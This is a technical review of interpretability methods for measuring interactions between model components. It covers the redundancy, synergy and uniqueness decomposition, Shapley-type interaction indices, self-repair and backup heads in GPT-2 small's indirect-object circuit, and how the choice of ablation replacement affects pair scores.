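
The gain of component i in context T is v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T), the quantity that the Shapley value averages. (The paper measures a loss, where lower is better, so v here is minus the loss.) Instead of averaging, Aghilar and colleagues take the lowest and the highest gain in any context, and the stand-alone gain, which is the gain with every other component in the pool ablated. They then define

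- uniqueness = lowest gain
- redundancy = stand-alone gain − lowest gain
- synergy = highest gain − stand-alone gain

These add up to the highest gain. A component is redundant to the extent that other components can lower its contribution below what it achieves alone, and synergistic to the extent that they can raise it above that level.

| Output | Lowest gain | Stand-alone gain | Highest gain | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
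|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two components adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR of two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each pair gets two numbers. Its synergy is the largest positive pair difference in any context, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative one. Either is 0 if no context has a difference of that sign. When any two of three components are enough, every pair has a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1, even though its single score is 0. The score from any averaging index always lies between minus the redundancy and the synergy.

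The component profiles do less well on this example. The last two rows of the table are identical, although a component in the last row becomes superfluous once both others are present. Its gain then falls back to its stand-alone value of 0 but not below it, which does not count as redundancy under the definition. In a pool of only two components, a pair has a single context, so one of its two numbers is 0 and the other is the size of the pair difference. Together they carry the same information as a signed score.

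The scheme comes from Hi-Fi (High-order Interactions for Feature Importance), a method for tabular data. In *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024) measured how much a feature reduces the error of a regression, and fitted a new regression for every set of features. Their synergy therefore mixes interactions with correlations in the data. In their toy example, two correlated features count as synergistic even though the target depends linearly on both, and this synergy would vanish if the features were independent. Aghilar and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and fill in the missing features with draws from a background distribution, so they test what that model uses rather than what a newly fitted model could learn.

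### The three-way XOR theorem

The main theorem concerns a function of three random bits that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If a random bit replaces any one of the three, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other two are. So v(S) = 1/2 for every set S that lacks at least one input, and v is the true output y when all three are kept. The dividend of a pair is

1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0

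and the dividend of the triple is

y − 3 · 1/2 + 3 · 1/2 − 1/2 = y − 1/2

which is +1/2 or −1/2 depending on the input. Single inputs have dividends of 0 as well.

According to the theorem, "faithful" indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair a score of 0, while "projective" indices such as the Shapley interaction index give +1/4 or −1/4. The new decomposition uses squared loss. The expected loss is 0 if the model has all three bits and 1/2 otherwise, because a random answer is wrong half the time. Every input therefore has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that signed pair scores either omit the synergy or assign it to the wrong place.

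The claim about Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap is only partly right. When the only non-zero dividend is on the triple, the function behaves like a three-way AND worth 1/2 or −1/2. Under the formulas of Dhamdhere and colleagues, Shapley-Taylor at maximum order two gives each pair a third of that dividend. Under the formulas of Tsai and colleagues, Faith-Shap gives each pair half of it.

| Index | Pair score at maximum order two | Pair score at maximum order three |
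|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | ±1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ±1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | ±1/4 | ±1/4 |

The proof assumes that the pair scores of the faithful indices never include dividends from larger sets. For this function, that holds when the analyst also reports triples, but then the triple's score contains the whole ±1/2. An analyst who reports only pairs gets non-zero pair scores. The synergy disappears only if someone computes the triple's score and then leaves it out.

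A weaker claim still holds. A pair score of 1/4 doesn't show whether the effect belongs to the pair or to a larger set. But the proposed replacement, separate synergy and redundancy scores, has the same problem. For example, a three-way AND worth 1/2 and a sum of three two-way ANDs, one per pair and each worth 1/2, both give every pair a synergy of 1/2 and a redundancy of 0, because the largest pair difference is the same. The Shapley interaction index does distinguish them, giving each pair 1/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

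XOR is also an odd choice for showing that a score mixes three kinds of contribution, because it contains only one of them. The case where any two of three components are enough shows this much better. Aghilar and colleagues say the theorem is "not a universal impossibility statement", but they write in their abstract that signed pair scores "fundamentally conflate" the three kinds.

### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

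The transformer experiment uses ten heads from the IOI circuit: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, the induction head L5H5, the duplicate-token head L3H0 and the previous-token head L4H11. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, which is few enough to run them all. Aghilar and colleagues replaced the output of each ablated head with its mean over 30 three-name sentences and averaged the logit difference over 30 normal prompts. They repeated this for five random samples of prompts, which took about 21 minutes in total on one CPU.

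In the appendix, heads outside a subset get the mean activation, so a subset lists the heads kept. This matters for the single-head results because it makes the stand-alone gain the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, not the more familiar effect of removing one head from the intact model. The claim that L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 are "nearly invisible to first-order patching" therefore applies only to restoring them. The pair results would be the same if subsets listed the ablated heads, since that would only change which context each pair difference belongs to, and the extremes are taken over all contexts.

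A second run used 26 heads. The table gives each group's average synergy and redundancy per pair, and its number of pairs in the ten-head run.

| Pair of roles | Pairs | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
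| Name mover, S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
| Name mover, induction | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
| Name mover, duplicate-token | 3 | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
| Name mover, previous-token | 3 | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| S-inhibition, induction | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| S-inhibition, duplicate-token | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| S-inhibition, previous-token | 4 | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
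| Induction, duplicate-token | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Induction, previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Duplicate-token, previous-token | 1 | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.074 |

The most convincing result is that S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them show almost no redundancy. Their redundancy averages at most 0.003 in the ten-head run, so the pair difference is practically never negative in any of a pair's 256 contexts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same sign with all other heads kept and with a different replacement value. The two-number format is useful here because a signed score from one context could not have shown that the sign is stable across contexts.

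The paper's reading of same-role pairs is wrong, however. A caption calls them "redundancy-dominated", and the appendix reports that this prediction holds. But in the ten-head run, the name movers have a synergy of 0.272 and a redundancy of 0.165, and synergy exceeds redundancy by even more for the S-inhibition heads, as the main text correctly says. Redundancy is slightly larger than synergy in the 26-head run, where the name movers also include L10H10, a head that Wang and colleagues class as a backup. Whether same-role heads are mainly redundant or synergistic therefore depends on which heads are included. The appendix also names L5H5 and L7H3 as the most synergistic pair, with synergy exceeding redundancy by 0.193. This can't be right, because the four pairs of that type average 0.380.

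L9H6, a name mover, has a stand-alone gain of 0.153 and a redundancy of 1.368, about nine times as large, but no head can duplicate more than it contributes alone. The redundancy is so large because the head's lowest gain is −1.214, so in some context restoring L9H6 makes the answer much worse. Aghilar and colleagues rightly keep the negative value instead of rounding it up to zero, but "harmful in some contexts" would describe the head better than "redundant".

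In the 26-head run, the three name movers have negative stand-alone gains, from −0.616 to −0.299, while the two negative name movers have gains of +1.052 and +1.169. The roles look reversed, probably because both types attend mostly to "John" when the S-inhibition heads are ablated, so the name movers promote the wrong name and the negative name movers suppress it.

### Tests with a known answer

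On synthetic data, researchers know in advance which features should be redundant or synergistic. Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on a dataset with eight features: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic triple and one feature that acts alone. They correlated their estimates with these labels over five runs.

| Quantity | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness of each feature | 0.978 |
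| Synergy of each feature | 0.846 |
| Redundancy of each feature | 0.185 |
| Synergy of each pair | 0.912 |
| Redundancy of each pair | 0.261 |

The method recovers uniqueness and synergy well but barely detects redundancy, a serious weakness in a method meant to separate redundancy from synergy. The redundancy labels may partly explain this. They describe features that carry the same information in the data, but a network can use both features additively or ignore one of them. In either case, a method that tests the network would find little redundancy.

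The paper's most striking figure is a ratio of up to 411 between the new scores and the signed ones on the XOR data. The ratio is the summed sizes of uniqueness, synergy and redundancy divided by the size of a pair score, so larger new scores raise it whether or not they are correct. The theorem's values would give a ratio of only 2 for the Shapley interaction index (1/2 divided by 1/4) and 3 for Shapley-Taylor at maximum order two. The gap probably arises because the signed scores describe the network's predictions while the new ones describe its loss. For predictions, the pair score is +1/4 on half of the inputs and −1/4 on the other half, so averaging over inputs would nearly cancel it. The pair score would be +1/4 on every input if it were computed from the loss.

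Aghilar and colleagues compared two background distributions, uniform random bits and values resampled from the data, and the choice had a moderate effect. Averaged over three synthetic datasets, uniqueness changed by 0.023, redundancy by 0.098 and synergy by 0.105, and the ranking of features stayed stable. On the eight-feature dataset, the changes in redundancy and synergy were almost twice as large, at 0.184 and 0.190. These checks cover tabular and image models but not the attention heads.

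### What extremes leave out

Highest gains do not add up to the output. In an AND of n components, each has a synergy of 1, so the synergies sum to n, while the output is 1. The highest gains of the ten IOI heads sum to 9.44, but the intact model's logit difference on this task averages only about 3.56. A researcher therefore can't use highest gains to work out what share of a behaviour comes from a given head or pair, and the main purpose of the efficiency axiom is to make that possible.

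Each extreme also depends on a single context. Suppose a pair difference is +0.3 in one of 256 contexts and −0.1 in the other 255. The pair would count as mainly synergistic, even though its heads are redundant in almost every context. Adding components to the pool adds contexts, so the true extremes can only stay the same or move further apart. Yet the lowest gain of L9H6 rose from −1.214 to −1.061 when the pool grew from 10 heads to 26. The 26 heads have 67 million subsets, and the second run probably missed the contexts where L9H6 does the most harm. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe estimates of uniqueness from partial samples as upper bounds. If every measured loss is accurate to within ε, redundancy and synergy are accurate only to within 4ε.

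The format also doesn't prevent cancellation. The IOI experiment averages the logit difference over 30 prompts before finding the extremes. If, in the same contexts, a pair is synergistic on half the prompts and equally redundant on the other half, both of its numbers can be 0. The analyst could avoid this by computing the extremes separately for each prompt, much as *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) extends Hi-Fi from whole datasets to individual cases.

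The line between redundancy and synergy also depends on a choice of baseline. Aghilar and colleagues measure both relative to what a component gains alone. If any two of three components are enough, each component gains 0 alone, 1 with one other and 0 with both others. It is purely synergistic when measured from the empty context, because adding another component raises its contribution. But the same component is purely redundant when measured from the intact model, where removing another component raises its contribution.

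Information theory has the same difficulty in a precise form. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: one unique to each source, one redundant and one synergistic. Shannon's theory supplies three equations for these four unknowns, so every decomposition needs an extra assumption. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, work out what this means for the information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi. (Marinazzo also co-wrote the original Hi-Fi paper.) Take the AND of two random bits, where each bit carries 0.311 bits of information about the output and both together carry 0.811:

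| Decomposition | Unique to each source | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0 | 0.311 | 0.500 |

Both rows satisfy all three equations, and Van Santen and colleagues consider both defensible for the AND gate. They prove that, for two sources, Hi-Fi gives the least redundancy and synergy and the most uniqueness of any decomposition without negative parts. In this case, its redundancy and synergy are the positive and negative parts of one signed number. If two sources share one bit of the target and jointly determine another by XOR, the redundancy and synergy cancel, and Hi-Fi gives zero for both. The other measures in their comparison give one bit of each. With three sources, there are 18 parts and only seven equations, and Hi-Fi is no longer a partial information decomposition. These results do not carry over directly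 to a model's loss under ablation, but they weaken the case that unique, redundant and synergistic contributions exist independently of the chosen decomposition.

Aghilar and colleagues would accept part of this argument. They say their method explains a fixed model under a stated intervention, and they claim no "uniquely correct background". They treat the background distribution as part of the definition of what they measure, and they ask researchers to justify it and test alternatives. They also call their formula for pairs a convention. This meets the statisticians' demand for a stated distribution, but it doesn't explain why the extremes should represent all contexts, or why the stand-alone gain should divide redundancy from synergy. Researchers studying a pool of ten heads don't have to settle those questions before publishing. They can release all 1,024 measured outputs in a small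 file, which readers can use to compute the extremes, any of the averaging indices, or the share of contexts in which a pair is redundant.

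## Does it matter which other components are active?

A pair of components has one pair difference for every context, and the positions above differ on whether any context should take priority. Candidates include the intact model (with every other component kept), the fully ablated model, and an average over everything in between. Each is a sensible choice, but they measure different things about a component.

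### What each context is good for

A deployed model always runs with all its components. An engineer who plans to delete one attention head wants to know what the model loses while the other heads keep running, and this can only be measured in the intact context. Measuring in this context also disturbs the model least. But a pair difference requires four runs, three of which ablate something, so every interaction score depends partly on the behaviour of an ablated model.

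Restoring a component to a fully ablated model shows what it can do by itself. This is useful for finding every head that can produce "Mary", because any other head that does the same job is still ablated and can't mask the restored head's effect. But the test misses the many heads that work only through other heads, such as the S-inhibition head L8H6.

Averaging a component's effect over different sets of active components can reveal effects that tests on the intact and fully ablated models miss. For example, if any two of three components are enough to produce an output, removing one from the intact model changes nothing, since two remain. Restoring one to the fully ablated model also changes nothing, since one is too few. An analyst who checks only these two cases will conclude that all three components are irrelevant, although together they produce the whole output. Each component matters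 only when exactly one of the others is active, and an average includes those cases. However, most contexts in a large pool leave out dozens of heads at once, and a model in that state may behave very differently from normal.

### Self-repair

These answers differ most when a model compensates for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds straight to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers run on the changed input.

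For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. Later layers made up for part of the loss, and around the middle of the network they restored about 70% of it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

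Some of this compensation happens without a backup component. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the preferred answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives an example in which an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7. Ablating the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3. The pair difference is 0.3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.7, which is negative, as it would be for a component and its backup. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by ablating the later component alone, which changes nothing if that component is a pure backup but raises the logit from 0.3 to 1 in this example.

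The same study also tested single heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. On a million tokens of training text, many later heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, as did heads in other model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

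*Explorations of Self-Repair* found that layer normalisation alone offset roughly 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The figure covers only the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and the paper treats it as a rough indication. Layer norm rescales its input, so this offset occurs without another component taking over the head's work. This is probably the best argument for staying close to the intact model. The paper also warns that more of the self-repair may be a by-product of forcing the network into states that no input would produce. If so, a backup's growth under ablation is a response to damage and doesn't show how the intact model works.

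But the backup name movers sometimes copy names on general text even without any ablation. They also start copying names when researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers usually read. Heads in successive layers may respond to the same signal that a name is needed, with the first head to supply the name also canceling the signal. Ablating the name movers would then leave the signal in place for later heads. This explanation must be incomplete, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such backups.

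### Two stones and one bottle

McGrath and colleagues asked which layer is responsible for an output if one layer produces it in the intact network but others would produce it if that layer were ablated. They suggested looking to the study of actual causality, a branch of philosophy and computer science concerned with what caused a particular event. In its standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Suzy broke the bottle, even though her throw made no difference to whether it broke.

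The usual solution is to hold fixed something that actually happened, called a witness. Here the witness is the fact that Billy's stone never touched the bottle. With that held fixed, the bottle would not have broken if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw makes a difference.

In a transformer, a researcher can pin a backup head by overwriting its activation with the one from the normal run. The head then makes its normal contribution but can't contribute more when another head fails. Ablating it would remove the normal contribution too. A later head can therefore be in one of three states (free to respond, pinned or ablated), but the value function v(S) allows only two for each component.

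*Conditional Co-Ablation* contains enough measurements to compare all three for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The intact model's logit difference in this study is 2.57.

| State of the eight backup heads | Drop from ablating the three name movers |
|---|---|
| Free to respond | 0.28 |
| Pinned to their normal activations | 0.85 |
| Ablated | 1.00 |

The middle figure adds the further 0.57 loss from pinning after the name movers are removed. The last figure is the damage from ablating both groups, 1.30, minus the damage from ablating the backups alone, 0.30. Treated as two units, the groups have a pair difference of 0.28 − 1.00 = −0.72. This redundancy makes their joint damage 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

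Even 1.00 is far below the 2.52 that the name movers add directly to the logit difference in the normal run. Ablating them raises the direct contribution of the backups from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.1, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of about 1.2. So roughly half of the compensation among heads comes from outside the documented backup group. Part of that 1.2 is probably weaker opposition from the negative name movers, but the study doesn't break the figure down.

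### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Self-repair also affects which components a search finds. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the connections into a component as logic gates. It adds an ADDER gate to the usual AND and OR gates. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount regardless of the other. The paper illustrates the gates with a one-layer transformer whose two heads, A₁ and A₂, each output a constant.

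| Gate | Neither | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Both | Noising A₁ | Denoising A₁ | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in the earlier two-component examples, noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both methods find the inputs of an ADDER gate.

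Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, which can miss one or both inputs to an OR gate. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and permanently drops any whose removal barely changes the output. It drops whichever input to the OR gate it tests first, because the other still works, then keeps the other because nothing is left to replace it. A method that estimates each connection's effect with all others in place misses both inputs.

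This makes the results of a search partly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues ran each of three search methods 30 times with different random seeds. When the greedy search used only noising, its IOI circuits of 1,000 connections differed from one another by about 22 more connections than when it used both directions. For a method that learns which connections to keep, the gap was about 90 connections.

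Using both noising and denoising also makes it possible to sort the connections. Connections found only by noising are labelled AND, those found only by denoising OR, and those found by both ADDER. These labels were checked in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second AND connection did little further damage, removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one.

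The gates also fit the heads' roles. The inputs of an OR gate almost always come from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates tend to combine different roles. An induction head, for example, needs both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. Heads with the same role can still be more synergistic than redundant overall, as pairs of S-inhibition heads were in the ten-head experiment described earlier. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues classify connections into one component, whereas that experiment measured everything the heads do.

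However, the labels depend on a cut-off. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, the extra connections include some ADDER connections, which are then labelled AND. Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers equal, which is reasonable but still a convention. The scheme also has trouble when any two of three inputs are enough to produce the output, because neither noising nor denoising a single input has an effect. Such a function can be written as an OR of three ANDs, but the model may have no separate components that compute those ANDs.

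### Finding backups by removing what they replace

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses context dependence to search for heads. The researcher supplies a primary set, here the three name movers. The method ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set ablated, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. It measures an effect by how unevenly the ablation shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities in the normal run, so the researcher doesn't have to specify that "Mary" is the right answer.

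A short proof shows why the second context can be necessary. Let q be 1 if the primary set is active and 0 if it is ablated, and let b be the activation of a backup head. Suppose the output is

q + (1 − q)b

In the intact model, q is 1 and the output is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup therefore doesn't change the output, and the output's slope with respect to b is zero. Both are also true of a head that the output ignores, so no score based on either quantity can distinguish the backup from such a head. When q is 0, the output equals b, so the backup's effect can be measured.

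On IOI, the method ranks the eight documented backup heads with an AUC of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The best score based on the effects of single heads in the intact model has an AUC of 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers are removed, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, gives 0.758. Comparing the two contexts therefore identifies backups much better than using either one alone.

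The researchers also tested whether any equally severe damage would expose the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. When each of the 16 best matches was used as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40. The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, which is hard to explain if self-repair is only a general reaction to damage.

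Two things make the comparison with the intact model less impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by ablating the name movers, so a method that does the same has an advantage. But the method does even better (0.983) on a second set of five likely backups, which were chosen without ablating the name movers. The more serious problem is that measuring which heads tend to be active together with the name movers in the intact model gives an AUC of 0.93. So the intact model contains information about its backups, although the effects of single ablations don't reveal it. But activity alone can't show whether a head does more when the name movers fail.

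### Why one comparison covers all orders

The growth in a head's effect includes more than its pair interactions. Let D(M) be the damage from ablating a set M, and split D into interaction terms, one for each set of ablated components. For a head u and a primary set of two heads, s and t, the growth is

[D(u, s, t) − D(s, t)] − D(u) = I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

Subtracting D(s, t) from D(u, s, t) cancels every term without u, and subtracting D(u) removes the effect of u by itself. This leaves the sum of all interactions, of any order, between u and the primary set. For three name movers, that sum has seven terms, and two measurements involving u are enough to find it without estimating any term separately.

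Like the cross-interactions in the mediation analysis, these pair terms have the opposite sign to the pair difference, so a backup has a positive term. The whole sum is minus the pair difference between u and the primary set, with the primary set treated as one unit. For the logit difference, this is the same kind of quantity as the −0.26 between L10H2 and the name movers.

Interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. The ranking also uses the squared size of the effects, so a head that becomes more harmful can score as highly as one that becomes more helpful. The higher orders matter little here, since using only the pair terms gives an AUC of 0.927 instead of 0.941, although it takes 567 runs of the model rather than 283.

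The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The researchers compared their scores with a direct measure of repair, made by pinning each head, in 12 combinations of prompts and primary sets. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. They also tested eight other models by ablating the main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the method. In every model, this did more damage than ablating the induction heads with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7 across model families. But choosing the ten heads with a gradient-based score computed on the intact model gave a factor of 6.9. Outside IOI, there is little evidence so far that comparing two contexts finds more important heads than a good score from one context.

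### Pinning without knowing the backups

To pin the name movers' backups, a researcher has to know which heads they are. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) avoids this requirement by averaging over many randomly chosen sets of later components to pin. As described earlier, this procedure moved the name movers from far behind their backups to well ahead of them. The result matches the intuition about Suzy, but it depends on how often each set of witnesses is drawn, which is another way of weighting contexts.

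The JuntaLearner algorithm makes this kind of search practical in larger models. It gives each head a number that determines how likely the head is to be drawn. At each step it draws several sets of heads, ablates each set on pairs of prompts, and raises the numbers of the heads whose sets did the most damage. It can pin none, half or all of the later heads during ablation. The sets start large and shrink during training, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small. A large set may include a name mover together with its backups, which exposes their joint effect without any pinning. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes to ablate each of the 1,024 heads separately.

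The researchers trained 572 configurations across their three models and five tasks, and estimated how pinning all later heads changed the results compared with pinning none. They added a third measure to the two described earlier, task-specific damage, which subtracts the average harm to other tasks. The table gives each estimated change divided by its standard deviation, so values between about −2 and 2 are weak evidence.

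| Model | Damage when removed | Performance when kept alone | Task-specific damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.8 | −2.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The only clear effect of pinning is that Qwen3's top heads perform worse when kept alone. The gain in task-specific damage on Qwen3 is small relative to its uncertainty, although the best configuration by that measure used pinning on all five tasks. The default settings for all three models pin nothing.

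All three measures, however, let the remaining heads respond. They therefore test a ranking learned with pinned heads under conditions where no head is pinned, and it would be surprising if the ranking did better there. The results suggest that pinning predicts the effect of an ordinary ablation poorly. They provide much less evidence about whether pinning identifies the heads that produce the answer in a normal run, which was the reason for introducing witnesses.

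### A real effect without a privileged context

Context dependence is well established. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the name movers' output in GPT-2 small by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' output rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%, while randomly chosen heads changed by less than 1%. Layer norm doesn't explain this response. With its scaling factors fixed at their normal values, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect, and the AUC rose to 0.983. Self-repair also appears in other model families and on ordinary text, and it is visible in the raw outputs without choosing an interaction index.

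The drops of 0.28, 0.85 and 1.00 for the same three name movers are all facts about GPT-2 small, each under its own conditions. An engineer who wants to prune those heads needs the 0.28, because the backups will be free to respond. The 0.85 is more useful for explaining how the model normally arrives at "Mary", because it excludes help that the backups don't give in a normal run. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can still do the task by another route has to ablate the backups as well, and would be badly misled by the 0.28. More experiments can make each number more precise, but they can't determine which one should represent the importance of the name movers, so the analyst has to choose.

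## Does it matter what replaces a removed component?

The drops of 0.28 and 1.00 for the name movers come from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which sets the output of each ablated head to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead replace the same heads' activations with those from a sentence with three different names. Later layers receive different inputs in the two cases, so the interaction scores may differ too.

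### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Zero ablation stops a component from adding anything to the residual stream. Deleting a head has the same effect, so zero ablation is the natural test for pruning. It is a worse test of what information the head carries, because part of the head's output may be the same on every prompt. Later layers learned their weights with that constant part present, and zeroing removes it along with everything else. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) adds that zeroing produces activations unlike those the model normally has. A drop in performance could then mean that the removed connection mattered, or only that the unusual activations disrupted the model.

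Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a set of prompts. It keeps the constant part and removes whatever is specific to the current prompt. But the average can be an activation that no input produces. If a head outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, which it never outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid mean ablation on IOI because no altered prompt corresponds to the average. There is therefore no altered run into which they could insert normal activations, so the pure effect and INT are undefined.

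Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation from another prompt, which shows what changes when one component responds to a different input. The inserted activation comes from a real prompt, but no prompt produces the resulting combination, in which one head responds to the Louvre while the others respond to the Colosseum. The replacement also adds information, so an activation that promotes "Paris" hurts the answer "Rome" more than one that promotes nothing.

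Optimal ablation replaces a removed component's output with a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) train the constants to keep the ablated model's output probabilities close to the intact model's. No constant could have prevented the damage that remains, so a badly chosen constant can't make a component look important. But the trained constant may be a value that no input produces.

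Pair scores add a difficulty because the best constants for two components together may differ from the best constants for each alone. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independently 1 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the analyst chooses constants that minimise the average absolute error. The best constant for either component alone is 0. When both are ablated, the best total is 1, because the sum is 0 on 36% of prompts, 1 on 48% and 2 on 16%. On a prompt where both are 1, the pair difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = +1, even though the function only adds the two components. An analyst can avoid this by fitting one constant per component and reusing it in every run, but those constants are no longer optimal for pairs.

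### How a replacement changes the sign

In the baseline functional ANOVA, the product of two activations has a pair difference of (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the replacement values. The table shows this calculation from the four runs for x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Replacements (b₁, b₂) | Both kept | Only 1 kept | Only 2 kept | Neither kept | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
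| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Every row uses the same function and index. In the middle row, the replacement equals component 1's activation, so ablating component 1 changes nothing. In the last row, the replacement is larger than component 1's activation, so keeping component 1 lowers the output, but only when component 2 is also kept to multiply it.

For a product, the score is positive when both replacements lie on the same side of the actual activations and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Replacing both with 2 gives +1 again. Under mean ablation, the score can change sign from prompt to prompt even though the model always multiplies, because a component's activation is above its mean on some prompts and below it on others. If the analyst computes the means on the test prompts, the average score is the covariance of the two activations, so two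 uncorrelated heads would get an average score of zero however strongly the model combines them. Wang and colleagues averaged over a different kind of sentence, which avoids this particular problem.

Real activations are vectors, so a replacement can change their direction as well as their size. In the curvature formula from the mediation analysis, INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, the altered prompt determines the two δ vectors and the region over which H̄ averages the curvature.

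Mean and resample ablation can also give a pair different scores when they draw on the same prompts. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are both 0 on half of the altered prompts and both 2 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces each with 1 and gives a score of 0. Resampling gives (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1 on one half and (1 − 2)(1 − 2) = 1 on the other, so the average score is +1. When the output is the product of the two components' values, the two scores always differ by the covariance of the replacement values.

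Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters for six pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The model's task is to complete a year with a number above the starting year, and the altered prompts start in a year ending in 01. Their signs are again reversed here to match the pair difference.

| Pair | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0, MLP1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
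| MLP0, MLP2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
| MLP0, MLP3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| MLP1, MLP2 | −0.216 | −0.194 |
| MLP1, MLP3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
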